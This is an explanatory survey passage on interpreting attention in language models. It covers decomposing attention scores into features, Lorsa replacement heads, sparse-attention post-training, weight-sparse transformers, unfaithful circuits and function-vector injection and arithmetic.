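Most of the signals now lie along a single direction, which makes it easier to say what they represent. Franco, Rohr and colleagues had one language model describe each signal from the text where it was strongest. A judge model then tested whether the description fitted that text better than random text. By this criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B were interpretable. The criterion is lenient because a vague description can pass.

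The descriptions can show that the same head relies on different signals in different sentences, which a list of heads would not show. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads in GPT-2 mark *Kelly* with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 attends to *Kelly* because of it. When the correct name comes first in the sentence, that signal does not help, and head 9.9 attends to the name because of more generic signals about sentence structure.

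The SVD is exact, so the error in the 2024 method comes from the terms it discards. The method keeps only positive terms, although Franco and Crovella observed that a few strongly negative ones help determine when a head does *not* attend. One way to expose this error is to recompute the softmax at every position from the kept terms alone. If the negative terms mattered, positions that they normally suppress would now attract attention.

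ACC++ avoids that problem by checking the real attention weight, but its circuit depends on the threshold and the order of removal. It also doesn't trace signals back through MLPs, so if an MLP wrote the signal that made a head attend, the graph shows the MLP but not what caused it to write that signal. The method guarantees only an effect on attention, so the effect on the answer must be tested separately. On this task, ablating subsets of the signals often affected performance.

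### Replacing a layer's heads with many small ones

SVD treats the model's attention heads as its units of analysis, but these may be the wrong units. An earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suspect that heads contain several overlapping simple operations, and that a single operation may be spread over several heads. They call this attention superposition, by analogy with neurons that respond to unrelated concepts.

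Their remedy is low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. It leaves the original model's weights alone and trains a substitute for each attention layer, much as a transcoder substitutes for an MLP. Each small head reads a single number from every position and writes along a single direction:

`z_i = Σ_(j≤i) α_ij (w_v · x_j)`

`output of the head at i = z_i w_o`

The vectors `w_v` and `w_o` are learned. At each position, the layer keeps the K heads with the largest z, sets the others to zero, and adds up the outputs. Training minimises the squared difference between this sum and the output of the original attention layer. These are the sizes that He and colleagues used:

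| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Small heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Small heads active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query–key pairs of matrices | 96 | 256 |

The last row shows a compromise, because ideally each small head would also have its own one-dimensional query and key. The reconstruction became much worse when the query–key dimension fell below that of the original heads, so groups of 64 small heads in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share full-size queries and keys. Heads in a group have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write. The substitute fitted less well when He and colleagues forced it to use the original query and key matrices, so the groups aren't just relabelled copies of the original heads.

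Because a small head writes along one direction, its activation z is exactly the sum of one term per position, and we no longer need to choose an output direction first. Each term is the attention weight times the value, as in the invented table above.

In Pythia-160M, roughly half of the small heads correspond mainly to one original head, a quarter combine two, and the rest combine three or more. One small head, an induction head for the word *you*, is split almost equally between two original heads, so patching either one alone would have shown only part of its behaviour. The method also recovered known types of head, including successor heads (which continue a sequence such as Monday, Tuesday) and attention sinks. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* also reports character-level induction heads.

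The clearest example is how Llama-3.1-8B handles the prompt `36+62=`. Six small heads bring the two numbers to the last position, three for each number, and each head carries only partial information about its number. For the first number, one head is active when the number is between 27 and 43, one when its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and one when its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. For the second number, the conditions are a last digit of 2, a value from 55 to 99, and a value from 38 to 63. Only 62 satisfies all three.

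He and colleagues had GPT-4o write explanations of small heads and of sparse-autoencoder features, then predict activations from those explanations. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, the small heads scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. So the small heads are about as easy to interpret as the features, though neither is always easy. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine these heads with transcoders, so attention has its own nodes.

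A Lorsa layer doesn't reproduce the original layer exactly. In one comparison of training set-ups, about 11% of the variance in the original layer's output remained unexplained. That figure is an average over ordinary text, so it could hide a complete failure on a particular task. To test for this, researchers can insert the substitute layer into the model and check whether the model still answers *dirty*. If it doesn't, the missing part contains what the task needs. If it does, a later layer may have compensated for the error, so researchers can also patch the difference between the original and substitute outputs back in and measure how much the logit difference changes.

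He and colleagues found that the error correlates in both size and direction with that of sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer, so it isn't random noise. Two dictionary methods can therefore give matching results while both leaving out the same information.

The reconstruction error doesn't measure other limitations. Most of the small heads were inactive, which wastes computation but doesn't make the output less accurate. An operation that the model spreads over several layers will still be split across several substitutes, because each substitute covers one layer. The shared queries and keys also make it harder to explain why a particular small head attends where it does.

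### Explaining a score as pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address that last question using features instead of new heads. They developed the method at Anthropic to fill the gap left in attribution graphs by holding attention patterns fixed.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the stream at each position as a sum of active features, a constant bias and an error. Let `d_m` be the direction of feature m, with activation `a_m` at the query position and `a′_m` at the key position:

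`x_i = Σ_m a_m d_m + b + e_i`

`x_j = Σ_n a′_n d_n + b + e_j`

Putting these into the formula for the score gives

`s_ij = Σ_m Σ_n a_m a′_n (d_mᵀ Ω d_n) + terms that contain b or e`

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position. If their activations are 2 and 3, and `d_mᵀ Ω d_n` is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. With 50 active features at each position there are 2,500 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort them by size and read the largest first.

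They also need to know which head's score to explain. For an edge between two features in adjacent layers, they calculate each head's share, which they call its head loading:

`loading_h = a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) · α_h`

The source feature has activation `a_s` and direction `v_s`, the target feature has activation `a_t` and direction `v_t`, and `O_h V_h` is the transformation head h applies to a vector as it moves it from the source position to the target position. The last factor is the head's attention weight between the two positions. The expression is again attention weight times value, restricted to one source feature and one target feature.

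The calculation would be impractical if the features were many layers apart, because the number of chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge never passes through more than one attention layer. Unlike with transcoders, however, effects passing through the MLPs are then nonlinear, so an edge that includes them may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

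**An antonym in French.** In a test prompt close to the running example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completed *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("the opposite of 'small' is") with *grand*. An ordinary attribution graph had shown "small" features leading to "large" features, without explaining the reversal. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to trace those edges to a limited group of heads, and found that features for "opposite" at the query position contributed to those heads' scores. When they suppressed those features, the model stopped giving the opposite and began to predict *petit* or near-synonyms such as *faible*. Suppressing "adjective" features at the key position had a similar but smaller effect.

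So information about which operation to perform affects which positions these heads attend to. Injecting a task vector may work partly in the same way, by changing the queries of later heads, though this experiment didn't use one.

Asked to answer yes or no, the model says *Yes* when the question is whether a banana is yellow and *No* when it is whether a banana is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend from the colour to *banana* when the two fit together, and others attend when they don't. "Yellow" raises the attention score of the first group and lowers that of the second, and "red" does the reverse. They found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question.

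Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one at the query input of these heads changed the answer from *Yes* to *No*. The same heads seem to distinguish `18+5=23` from `18+6=23`. In the banana prompts, the edge carried fairly similar features for true and false statements but through different heads, so a graph that adds all the heads together would lose the distinction.

The sum of terms reproduces the attention score exactly, but only because it includes the error terms. If these are among the largest terms, the readable feature pairs explain little of the score. This happened with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. Kamath and colleagues showed that certain heads attended to the option marked by "correct answer" features, but they couldn't fully trace how the model arrived at those features because error terms obscured the inputs from other positions.

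Even a perfect account of one score leaves out how positions compete for the head's attention. The same pair of features may be present at several positions, in which case it can't explain why the head attended to one over the others. Comparing the sums for all the positions would reveal this, but the method doesn't yet identify the important inhibitory pairs automatically. Models with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, need an extra correction because the distance between two tokens affects the score without appearing in any feature.

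The explanations are also specific to a prompt. Kamath and colleagues name each head after what it does in that prompt and don't expect this to be its only role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for investigating attention heads, built around examining how a component behaves across a model's whole range of data.

A behaviour seldom depends on only one or two heads. In a prompt where Haiku had to repeat the name *Sally* after *Aunt*, Kamath and colleagues had to change the inputs of roughly 3–10% of the heads to control the answer. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that later heads had been compensating for the changes. The number of heads to inspect is also a practical obstacle. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses this by retraining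 the model so that far fewer heads and edges take part.

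## Retraining a model so that its attention is sparse

In an unmodified model, even a simple behaviour can involve dozens of heads, and each head puts some attention on every position it can read. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues change the model instead of the tracing method. They continue training it until most of its attention edges are exactly zero, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original.

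Two small transformers that learned to add two-digit numbers illustrate the aim. Both get the sums right, but the ordinary one spreads information about each digit over nearly all positions. The other was trained with a penalty on attention edges. In that model, each digit of the answer first attends to the two digits it depends on and then, in the next layer, to the carry only if there is one.

### A gate on every edge

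The method adds a gate to each attention edge. The gate is either 0 or 1, and the model draws it at random:

`A_ij ~ Bernoulli(σ(q_i · k_j))`

Here `q_i` is the head's query at position i and `k_j` is its key at position j. The logistic function, `σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))`, turns their dot product into the probability that the gate is open. The head then multiplies each ordinary softmax weight `α_ij` by its gate:

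`output at i = Σ_j A_ij α_ij v_j`

Because the gates use the queries and keys that the model already has, researchers can load the original weights unchanged. Some gates are closed at the start, which disturbs the model, but it recovers within a small number of training steps.

Suppose a head at the last arrow of the antonym prompt can read from three positions. The scores are invented, and the softmax divides them by 8, as it would for keys with 64 dimensions:

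| Position | Dot product | Probability that the gate is open | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cold* | 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| *hot* | 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| comma | −4 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The expected number of open edges is 0.98 + 0.50 + 0.02 = 1.50. An ordinary head would give the comma 19% of its attention, but here that edge is almost always zero. If only the first gate opens, the head writes 0.51 times the value vector at *cold*.

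The remaining weights are not scaled back up to sum to one, so a head whose gates are all closed outputs nothing. An ordinary head can't switch itself off this way, which may be why attention sinks are so common. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token remains high through the later layers, while in the sparse version it occurs mainly in the first three layers and almost disappears in the later ones.

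The gates also make the absolute size of a score matter. Adding 3 to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, but it raises the probability that the gate at *hot* is open from 50% to 95%.

The training penalty is the expected number of open gates:

`E|A| = Σ_ij σ(q_i · k_j)`

A random choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation (the Gumbel-softmax trick). The forward pass still uses exact zeros and ones.

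Draye and colleagues minimise this penalty under a constraint on the prediction loss CE, where τ is the highest loss they will accept:

`minimise Σ_l E|A_l| subject to CE ≤ τ`

The sum runs over the layers l. To enforce the constraint they introduce a multiplier λ and solve

`max_(λ>0) min_θ [Σ_l E|A_l| + λ(CE − τ)]`

Training alternates between adjusting the model's weights θ to lower the expression in brackets and adjusting λ to raise it. λ grows when the loss is above τ, which puts more weight on prediction, and shrinks when the loss is below τ, so that training closes more gates. When OLMo's loss jumped at around step 100,000, the pressure towards sparsity eased automatically until the model recovered. Researchers therefore have to choose an acceptable loss but not the strength of the penalty. Draye and colleagues also added a distillation term, which penalises differences between the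 sparse model's output probabilities and those of the original.

### Why simpler penalties fail

The usual way to encourage sparsity is to penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values. Softmax attention weights always sum to one, so training could not reduce this penalty. Other penalties can push individual weights towards zero, but a softmax never makes them exactly zero. A small weight can still carry information, because training can enlarge the value vector it multiplies.

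A top-k rule keeps only the k highest-scoring edges at each position and sets the rest to exactly zero. According to Draye and colleagues, imposing this rule directly on a trained model breaks its performance. A small k removes edges the model needs, and a larger k leaves too many to interpret. The rule also requires every head to keep the same number of edges at every position, even where the head has no role.

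### How many edges remain

Draye and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens. They retrained OLMo-7B on sequences of 512 tokens using LoRA, which trains low-rank corrections and leaves the original weights frozen. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo, each on a single GPU.

The original GPT-2 had a loss of 3.48 and the target was 3.50. The original OLMo had a loss of 2.25 and the target was 2.29. Both sparse models finished within 0.01 of their targets. At the target loss, the probability given to the actual next token is about 2% lower than in the original model for GPT-2 and 4% lower for OLMo. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges active and OLMo kept 0.44%.

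The number of active edges that 0.22% represents depends on which pairs of positions count as possible edges. A head can read from its own position and earlier ones, so a sequence of 64 tokens has 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 causal pairs. If 0.22% is a share of these, the average head has 4.6 active edges. If it is a share of all 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, including those in which a token would read from a later one, the average is 9.0. Draye and colleagues do not specify which total they use. With either total, most heads write nothing at most positions.

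The same percentage allows many more edges in a longer text:

| Model | Tokens | Active edges | Edges per head at each position (causal pairs) | Edges per head at each position (all pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 0.22% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| OLMo-7B | 512 | 0.44% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | about 0.4% | 16 | 33 |

Draye and colleagues argue that a top-k rule would keep too many edges even at k = 1. This holds for GPT-2 but not for the average head in the other two models. The objection that a fixed k cannot vary between heads and positions applies to all three.

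Draye and colleagues used the Llama model in a preliminary test on longer texts. They trained a dense version and a sparse version on the same 5 billion tokens, then tested both on retrieving an item hidden in a long text. The dense model's accuracy was 0.918 on one task and 0.925 on another, while the sparse model's was 0.919 and 0.922. This comparison is fairer than the ones for GPT-2 and OLMo, where only the sparse model had extra training. Extra training might also have improved the dense models, in which case the small rise in loss in those comparisons understates how much sparsity worsens performance.

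### Smaller circuits

To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues patched each component from a corrupted prompt and ranked the components by how much the patch changed the logit difference. They then kept the top ones active and froze the rest. The circuit was the smallest set of active components that preserved 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

One prompt was a string of 18 letters followed by its first 17 letters again, so the model only had to copy the 18th. The original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads for this, and the sparse version needed 9. Those 9 heads show the pattern of induction heads, with each token attending to an earlier one at a fixed distance.

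The other tasks included the *John and Mary* sentences and completing a year so that it comes after an earlier one. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges on these tasks. A researcher may therefore still have many heads to examine, though each reads from far fewer places.

The number of edges falls by a smaller factor in the circuits than in the whole model, which keeps 0.22% of its edges, or about 450 times fewer. The original models' circuits had evidently already excluded many of the edges that training later removed. An automatic circuit search on the original model therefore provides part of the same simplification without retraining.

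### "The opposite of 'large' is"

Sparse attention should also make attribution graphs easier to read, because fewer heads can account for each edge between features. Draye and colleagues built such graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

The main example is the prompt *The opposite of "large" is "*, which the model should continue with *small*. The sparse GPT-2's graph had 459 features before pruning and 82 after. Most belonged to four groups: opposition, size, text in quotation marks and the answer itself. The important connection runs from the position of *large* to the last position. Accounting for 80% of that connection took more than 40 heads in the original model and five in the sparse model.

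With only five heads, Draye and colleagues could examine what made each one attend to *large*. Features for quoted text contributed most to the queries, and features for "large" and "opposite" contributed most to the keys. Kamath and colleagues had also found "opposite" features influencing the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in that model the features acted on the queries. The selected heads in sparse GPT-2 then seem to convert information about "large" into a signal for *small*.

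An "opposite" feature can affect the key at *large* because the residual stream there also contains information from earlier words. Even a single edge can therefore carry information about more than the word at its source. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, 2021) found on three text classification tasks that an input word is only weakly related to the internal representation at its position, with or without sparse attention.

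The transcoders may also have made the mechanism look simpler than it is. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) uses a toy model whose true circuit is known, and finds that these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step effects. The sum matches the model's behaviour but hides the intermediate steps. This error could make it look as if five heads work in parallel between *large* and *small*. The difference between five heads and more than 40 is harder to explain this way, since the same kind of transcoder was applied to both models.

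### Does the small circuit describe the original model?

Retraining changes the weights, so the sparse model may use a circuit that the original never used. Draye and colleagues aim to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways, and they expect the circuits to differ.

On the *John and Mary* and year tasks, the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 overlapped by about 40–50%. How meaningful this is depends on the number of heads compared, because larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 15 heads from GPT-2's 144 would overlap by about 10% on average, and two random sets of 60 by about 42%.

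They compared each sparse head's active edges with the same number of top-weighted edges in the corresponding original head. The overlap was 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly paired heads. This probably understates the similarity, because many of the original model's largest weights fall on the first token, where they may have little effect, and the sparse model has mostly dropped those edges. Even so, the sparse circuit can't be treated as the original circuit with the unimportant edges removed.

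The evidence that the two models behave alike consists of three comparisons of their outputs:

- The matched loss shows that the sparse model predicts ordinary text about as well on average. An average can hide a local failure. If the loss rose by 2 nats on 1% of tokens, making the right token about seven times less likely there, the overall loss would rise by only 0.02.
- Distillation encourages the sparse model to give similar probabilities to the original on the training text, including for wrong answers. This is a stricter requirement than matching the loss.
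- The benchmarks show that sparse OLMo remains close to the original on a range of tasks. Two models with the same score can still get different questions right.

None of these comparisons shows that the two models produce their outputs in the same way. In a survey, Barez and colleagues, including Draye, suggest that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The results do show that a model can learn to work without most of its edges, but an edge that retraining can make unnecessary may still have mattered in the original model.

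A more direct test would be to remove from the original GPT-2 the nine heads that copy letters in the sparse version, and see whether copying fails. Researchers could also keep only those heads and see whether the model still copies letters. Until someone does this, it is a hypothesis that these heads do the copying in the original model. The objection doesn't apply if the sparse model is the one in use, because then its circuits are the ones that matter.

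### Sparse weights instead of sparse attention

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the model's weights sparse instead of its attention. They train small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. The fraction they keep shrinks during training, until in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections.

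The two groups also use "edge" differently. Draye and colleagues mean a link between two token positions, which can be open in one prompt and closed in another, while Gao and colleagues mean a nonzero weight connecting two parts of the network, which exists whatever the prompt.

| | Sparse attention | Sparse weights |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A trained model | A new model |
| What remains | 0.22–0.44% of attention edges in GPT-2 and OLMo | About 0.1% of weights in the sparsest models |
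| Circuit size | 5.4–97 times fewer attention edges | About 16 times fewer weight connections |
| Cost | 7 or 14 days on one GPU | 100–1,000 times the computation of an equally capable dense model |

The figure of 16 is an average over 20 simple coding tasks, for sparse and dense models with the same prediction loss. Gao and colleagues found each circuit by learning which parts of the model they could replace with average activations without raising the task loss above a target. Removing a circuit's parts from the full model severely damaged the model's performance.

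One circuit, with just 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, to find the opening mark, and the second's as its value, to copy the mark's type.

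**Counting brackets.** Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model and dense models of similar ability all made this mistake.

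That prediction is one answer to the objection about retrained models, because a mechanism found in a sparse model revealed an unexpected weakness in dense ones. The evidence is still indirect, since a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate activations between the two. They took a prompt with a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to the value for a single quote. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of producing a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The experiments show that the translated signals can change the dense model's answer, but they don't show that the dense model normally computes that answer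 with the same circuit.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that the approach has the downside of requiring new models to be trained, which is accepted because the resulting circuits are very clean. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

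### When a small circuit is misleading

The search for a small circuit in a sparse model can find mechanisms that the full model does not use. Drori (2026) reported this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, which repeated the weight-sparse experiments on three natural-language tasks. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable.

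In one test, Drori changed the right answers to nonsense, so that sentences about a man had to continue with *is* and sentences about a woman with *when*. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task, choosing between *he* and *she*, needed about 10 nodes. There was no reason to expect the full model to contain a circuit for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one by choosing which parts to remove.

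A second test used sentences with two names, where the correct pronoun refers to the first. In the prompts used to search for circuits, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by identifying the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. On prompts where both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits were wrong on nearly all of these prompts.

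Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori's experiments mostly set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suspects that using averages might give more faithful but larger circuits.

The circuits in the attention-sparse models may be less vulnerable, because Draye and colleagues ranked the components one by one instead of training a mask to find the best combination. But they tried both zero and mean ablation for each model and reported the smaller circuit, so the reported sizes are best cases for both the sparse and the original models. Testing the nine copying heads on other kinds of repeated text would show whether they generalise as the full sparse model does.

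### Sparse attention and clearer task vectors

If attention lets each position read only part of the prompt, the model may have to summarise the task in one place. Yang and colleagues tested this in their small linear-regression transformers. They compared ordinary attention with sliding windows of 3, 5 and 7 tokens, in which each token attends only to itself and the few tokens just before it.

A window of 3 tokens is just enough to pass a summary of the task from one example to the next. Each example consists of an input followed by its output, so the token for an output can attend to itself, its input and the previous output. If the previous output's position already holds this summary, the model can update it with the new example.

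The windows produced clearer task vectors. In a five-layer model with ordinary attention and six-dimensional inputs, injected vectors stopped working well once the prompt had more than a few examples. With any of the three windows, the vectors remained effective as the prompt grew, but the model learned slightly less well in context. Widening the window improved in-context learning but made the task vectors worse, and even with a window the vectors were not always stable.

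The short attention window may be a simpler explanation for part of the stability, because it limits how many examples can affect the vector. With a window of 3, each layer lets information travel at most two tokens further, so five layers can reach back only ten tokens, or five examples. The vector after 60 examples can therefore depend on no more examples than the vector after five. A window of 7 reaches back 15 examples, which is consistent with both the better learning and the less distinct vectors. The experiment can't separate the effect of having to write a summary from the effect of having fewer examples to summarise.

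Draye and colleagues' gates would avoid this confusion because they limit the number of edges but not their length. Extracting a task vector from the same language model before and after sparse post-training would show whether sparsity itself makes the task easier to locate.

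## Adding, combining and removing the located components

Once researchers have located a vector or a set of heads, they can add it to another run, combine it with other vectors, or remove it. Even if the intervention succeeds, they may not learn how the model normally performs the task.

### Layer, strength and position

Hendel and colleagues overwrote the residual stream with their task vector. Todd and colleagues add their function vector v to the stream at the last token instead:

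`h_l′ = h_l + v`

Adding preserves what the stream already holds about the query word, but it also preserves any signal that favours a different task.

The default layer for function vectors, about a third of the way through the network, can be a poor choice in newer models. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested function vectors on six tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. In Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy was 36% at a third of the depth and 57% at the best layer for each task. In Qwen 3 8B, the corresponding figures were 16% and 33%.

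Researchers can also multiply v by a strength factor. A weak vector may change nothing, while a very strong one can overwhelm the query, because each layer rescales the stream before processing it and so shrinks the query's contribution. The harm from too much strength is easiest to see in open-ended text. In AxBench, a benchmark in which the model has to work a given concept into its answers, a judge model rates whether the concept is present, how fluent the text is, and how well the answer follows the instruction. A zero on any of these makes the whole score zero. Ernst and colleagues chose the strength using five instructions and measured performance on five others.

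Researchers usually add the vector at the last token because the model predicts the next word there. For longer outputs, Todd and colleagues add it again at every new token.

### Antonyms in ordinary sentences

The antonym vector comes from prompts that list word pairs, but it also works in ordinary prose. Todd and colleagues put a query word x into five sentence templates and let GPT-J continue for five tokens. The table gives the percentage of continuations that contained the right antonym:

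| Beginning of the sentence | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5 | 55.2 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 0.3 | 67.7 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0 | 61.1 |
| (A longer sentence about looking x up in a dictionary) | 2.7 | 46.0 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4 | 52.7 |

The last template is the most striking, because its sentence calls for a synonym and the model with the vector added still gives an antonym about half the time. The scoring is lenient, since a continuation such as "not dirty" would count as correct for *clean*, but GPT-J without the vector almost never produced the antonym under the same scoring. The vector therefore doesn't depend on the list format it came from, and Todd and colleagues found that it also works with other prompt formats.

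The interventions can have side effects. With the French vector added, GPT-J completed *The word "daily" means* with *tous les jours*, but in another case it also translated the rest of the sentence. Todd and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector captures more than one-word translation. Adding the vector again at every new token may also contribute to this.

### Why the effect fades in late layers

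Function vectors lose their effect when they are added in late layers, which is evidence that they do not simply boost certain words. The largest models show the highest peak in earlier layers and the sharpest drop. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in the layers between where it is added and the output.

Experiments with trained vectors support only part of this conclusion. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* describes adding a vector θ at some layer, keeping the model's weights fixed, and adjusting θ by gradient descent to minimise

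`−log p(y | x, θ)`

where x is a query without examples and y is the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over seven tasks, these vectors beat extracted ones at every layer. They also kept a useful part of their effect in late layers. Late layers can therefore use a task vector, but it has to be a different one. When decoded with the model's output matrix, vectors trained for early layers gave unrelated tokens, while those trained for late layers gave words from the task.

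The same experiments included a test of whether the layers in between act linearly on the vector. For film reviews labelled *positive* or *negative*, a single matrix W approximately predicted the change in the final stream:

`h_final′ − h_final ≈ Wθ`

For early layers, W mainly rotates the vector towards the directions of the two labels. For late layers, it mainly stretches the vector and hardly rotates it. An extracted vector that still needs rotating would therefore fail if added at a late layer. The drop Todd and colleagues observed shows that intermediate layers have to transform the vector, but not that the transformation is nonlinear.

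However, a linear account can't fully explain antonyms or capitals. Wθ is the same for every query, so it promotes the same words each time, but the capitals vector promotes a different city for each country. Promoting the same words may be enough for film reviews if the model already leans towards the right label and only needs a push to use one of the two.

### Arithmetic with function vectors

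Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors combine by addition and subtraction. Given the list *Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France*, the task First-Copy has the answer *Italy*, First-Capital has *Rome*, and Last-Copy has *France*. They built a vector for a fourth task, whose answer is *Paris*, from the vectors for these three:

`Last-Capital = Last-Copy + First-Capital − First-Copy`

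This should work if each vector is the sum of one part that selects an item and another that determines the operation applied to it. The right-hand side is then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy), which equals last + capital.

These are the accuracies for GPT-J on all queries, including those it gets wrong with examples:

| Task, applied to the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
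|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Capitalise the word | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Capital city | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| English to French | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Past tense | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Plural | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Capitalised first letter | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Company that makes a product | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The combined vector scores higher than ten examples on three tasks. On capitals, the model scores 0.60 with the vector but only 0.32 with the examples, which is surprising because it evidently contains the information needed for the higher score. Perhaps examples that combine two operations are harder to interpret than examples of each operation alone.

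The combined vector's failures are informative on tasks the model can do from examples. With examples, the model scores 0.89 on the past tense and 0.45 on French, but with the combined vector it scores only 0.29 and 0.06. Selecting a word and transforming it may be harder to separate in these tasks, or the vectors may be too weak to work once combined. The extracted vectors also perform poorly on these tasks.

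Trained vectors can also be combined. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* adds a vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine nouns into feminine ones, and uses the sum to turn *actor* into *actrice*. The sum scored well above prompting with examples.

### Whether the model uses a vector that works

A trained vector need not resemble anything the model forms when it reads examples. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* compares the methods at several injection sites in Llama 3.1 8B, with these average accuracies in per cent:

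| Where the vector is added | Stream difference | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8 | 37.3 | 83.5 |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0 | 31.9 | 86.4 |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19.2 | 6.1 | 82.4 |
| Last token, layer 16, with eight examples in the prompt | 56.1 | 74.8 | 84.6 |

The "stream difference" is the residual stream from a prompt with examples minus the stream from one without.

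The second row is the best reason for caution, because a trained vector at the fourth token of the query can produce right answers even though the extracted vectors give no evidence that the model stores the task there. The model scores just under 80% with eight examples alone, so the trained vector also adds something that the examples do not. Training the vector is in effect a very small form of fine-tuning. On film reviews, the vector reached 92.9%, compared with 91.6% for a LoRA update with twice as many trained parameters.

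Some evidence connects trained vectors to the model's ordinary computation. When a trained vector was passed through the value and output matrices of all later heads, injecting the sum of the results recovered much of the vector's effect. Removing the 10% of heads with the greatest estimated influence did far more damage than removing a random 10%. These experiments show how the model processes the vector after injection, but not whether it uses the same heads to perform the task when it reads examples.

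A trained vector may also specify only the form of the answer. A vector trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46.2% on RTE, a similar dataset with the same two labels, *true* and *false*, and at most 1.3% on the other tasks reported. Random guessing between the two labels would score about 50% on RTE, so the vector seems to have transferred the labels without the ability to choose between them.

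An extracted vector is more likely to be part of the model's method, because it comes from a run in which the model performed the task. But a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Hendel and colleagues addressed this by injecting a vector that conflicted with the examples. The alternative is to remove a component and observe how the model's behaviour changes.

### Heads that support and oppose the answer

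Removing a component that responds to the task does not always make performance worse. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) found that some heads that respond to the examples support the right answer ("writers"), while others push against it ("cancellers").

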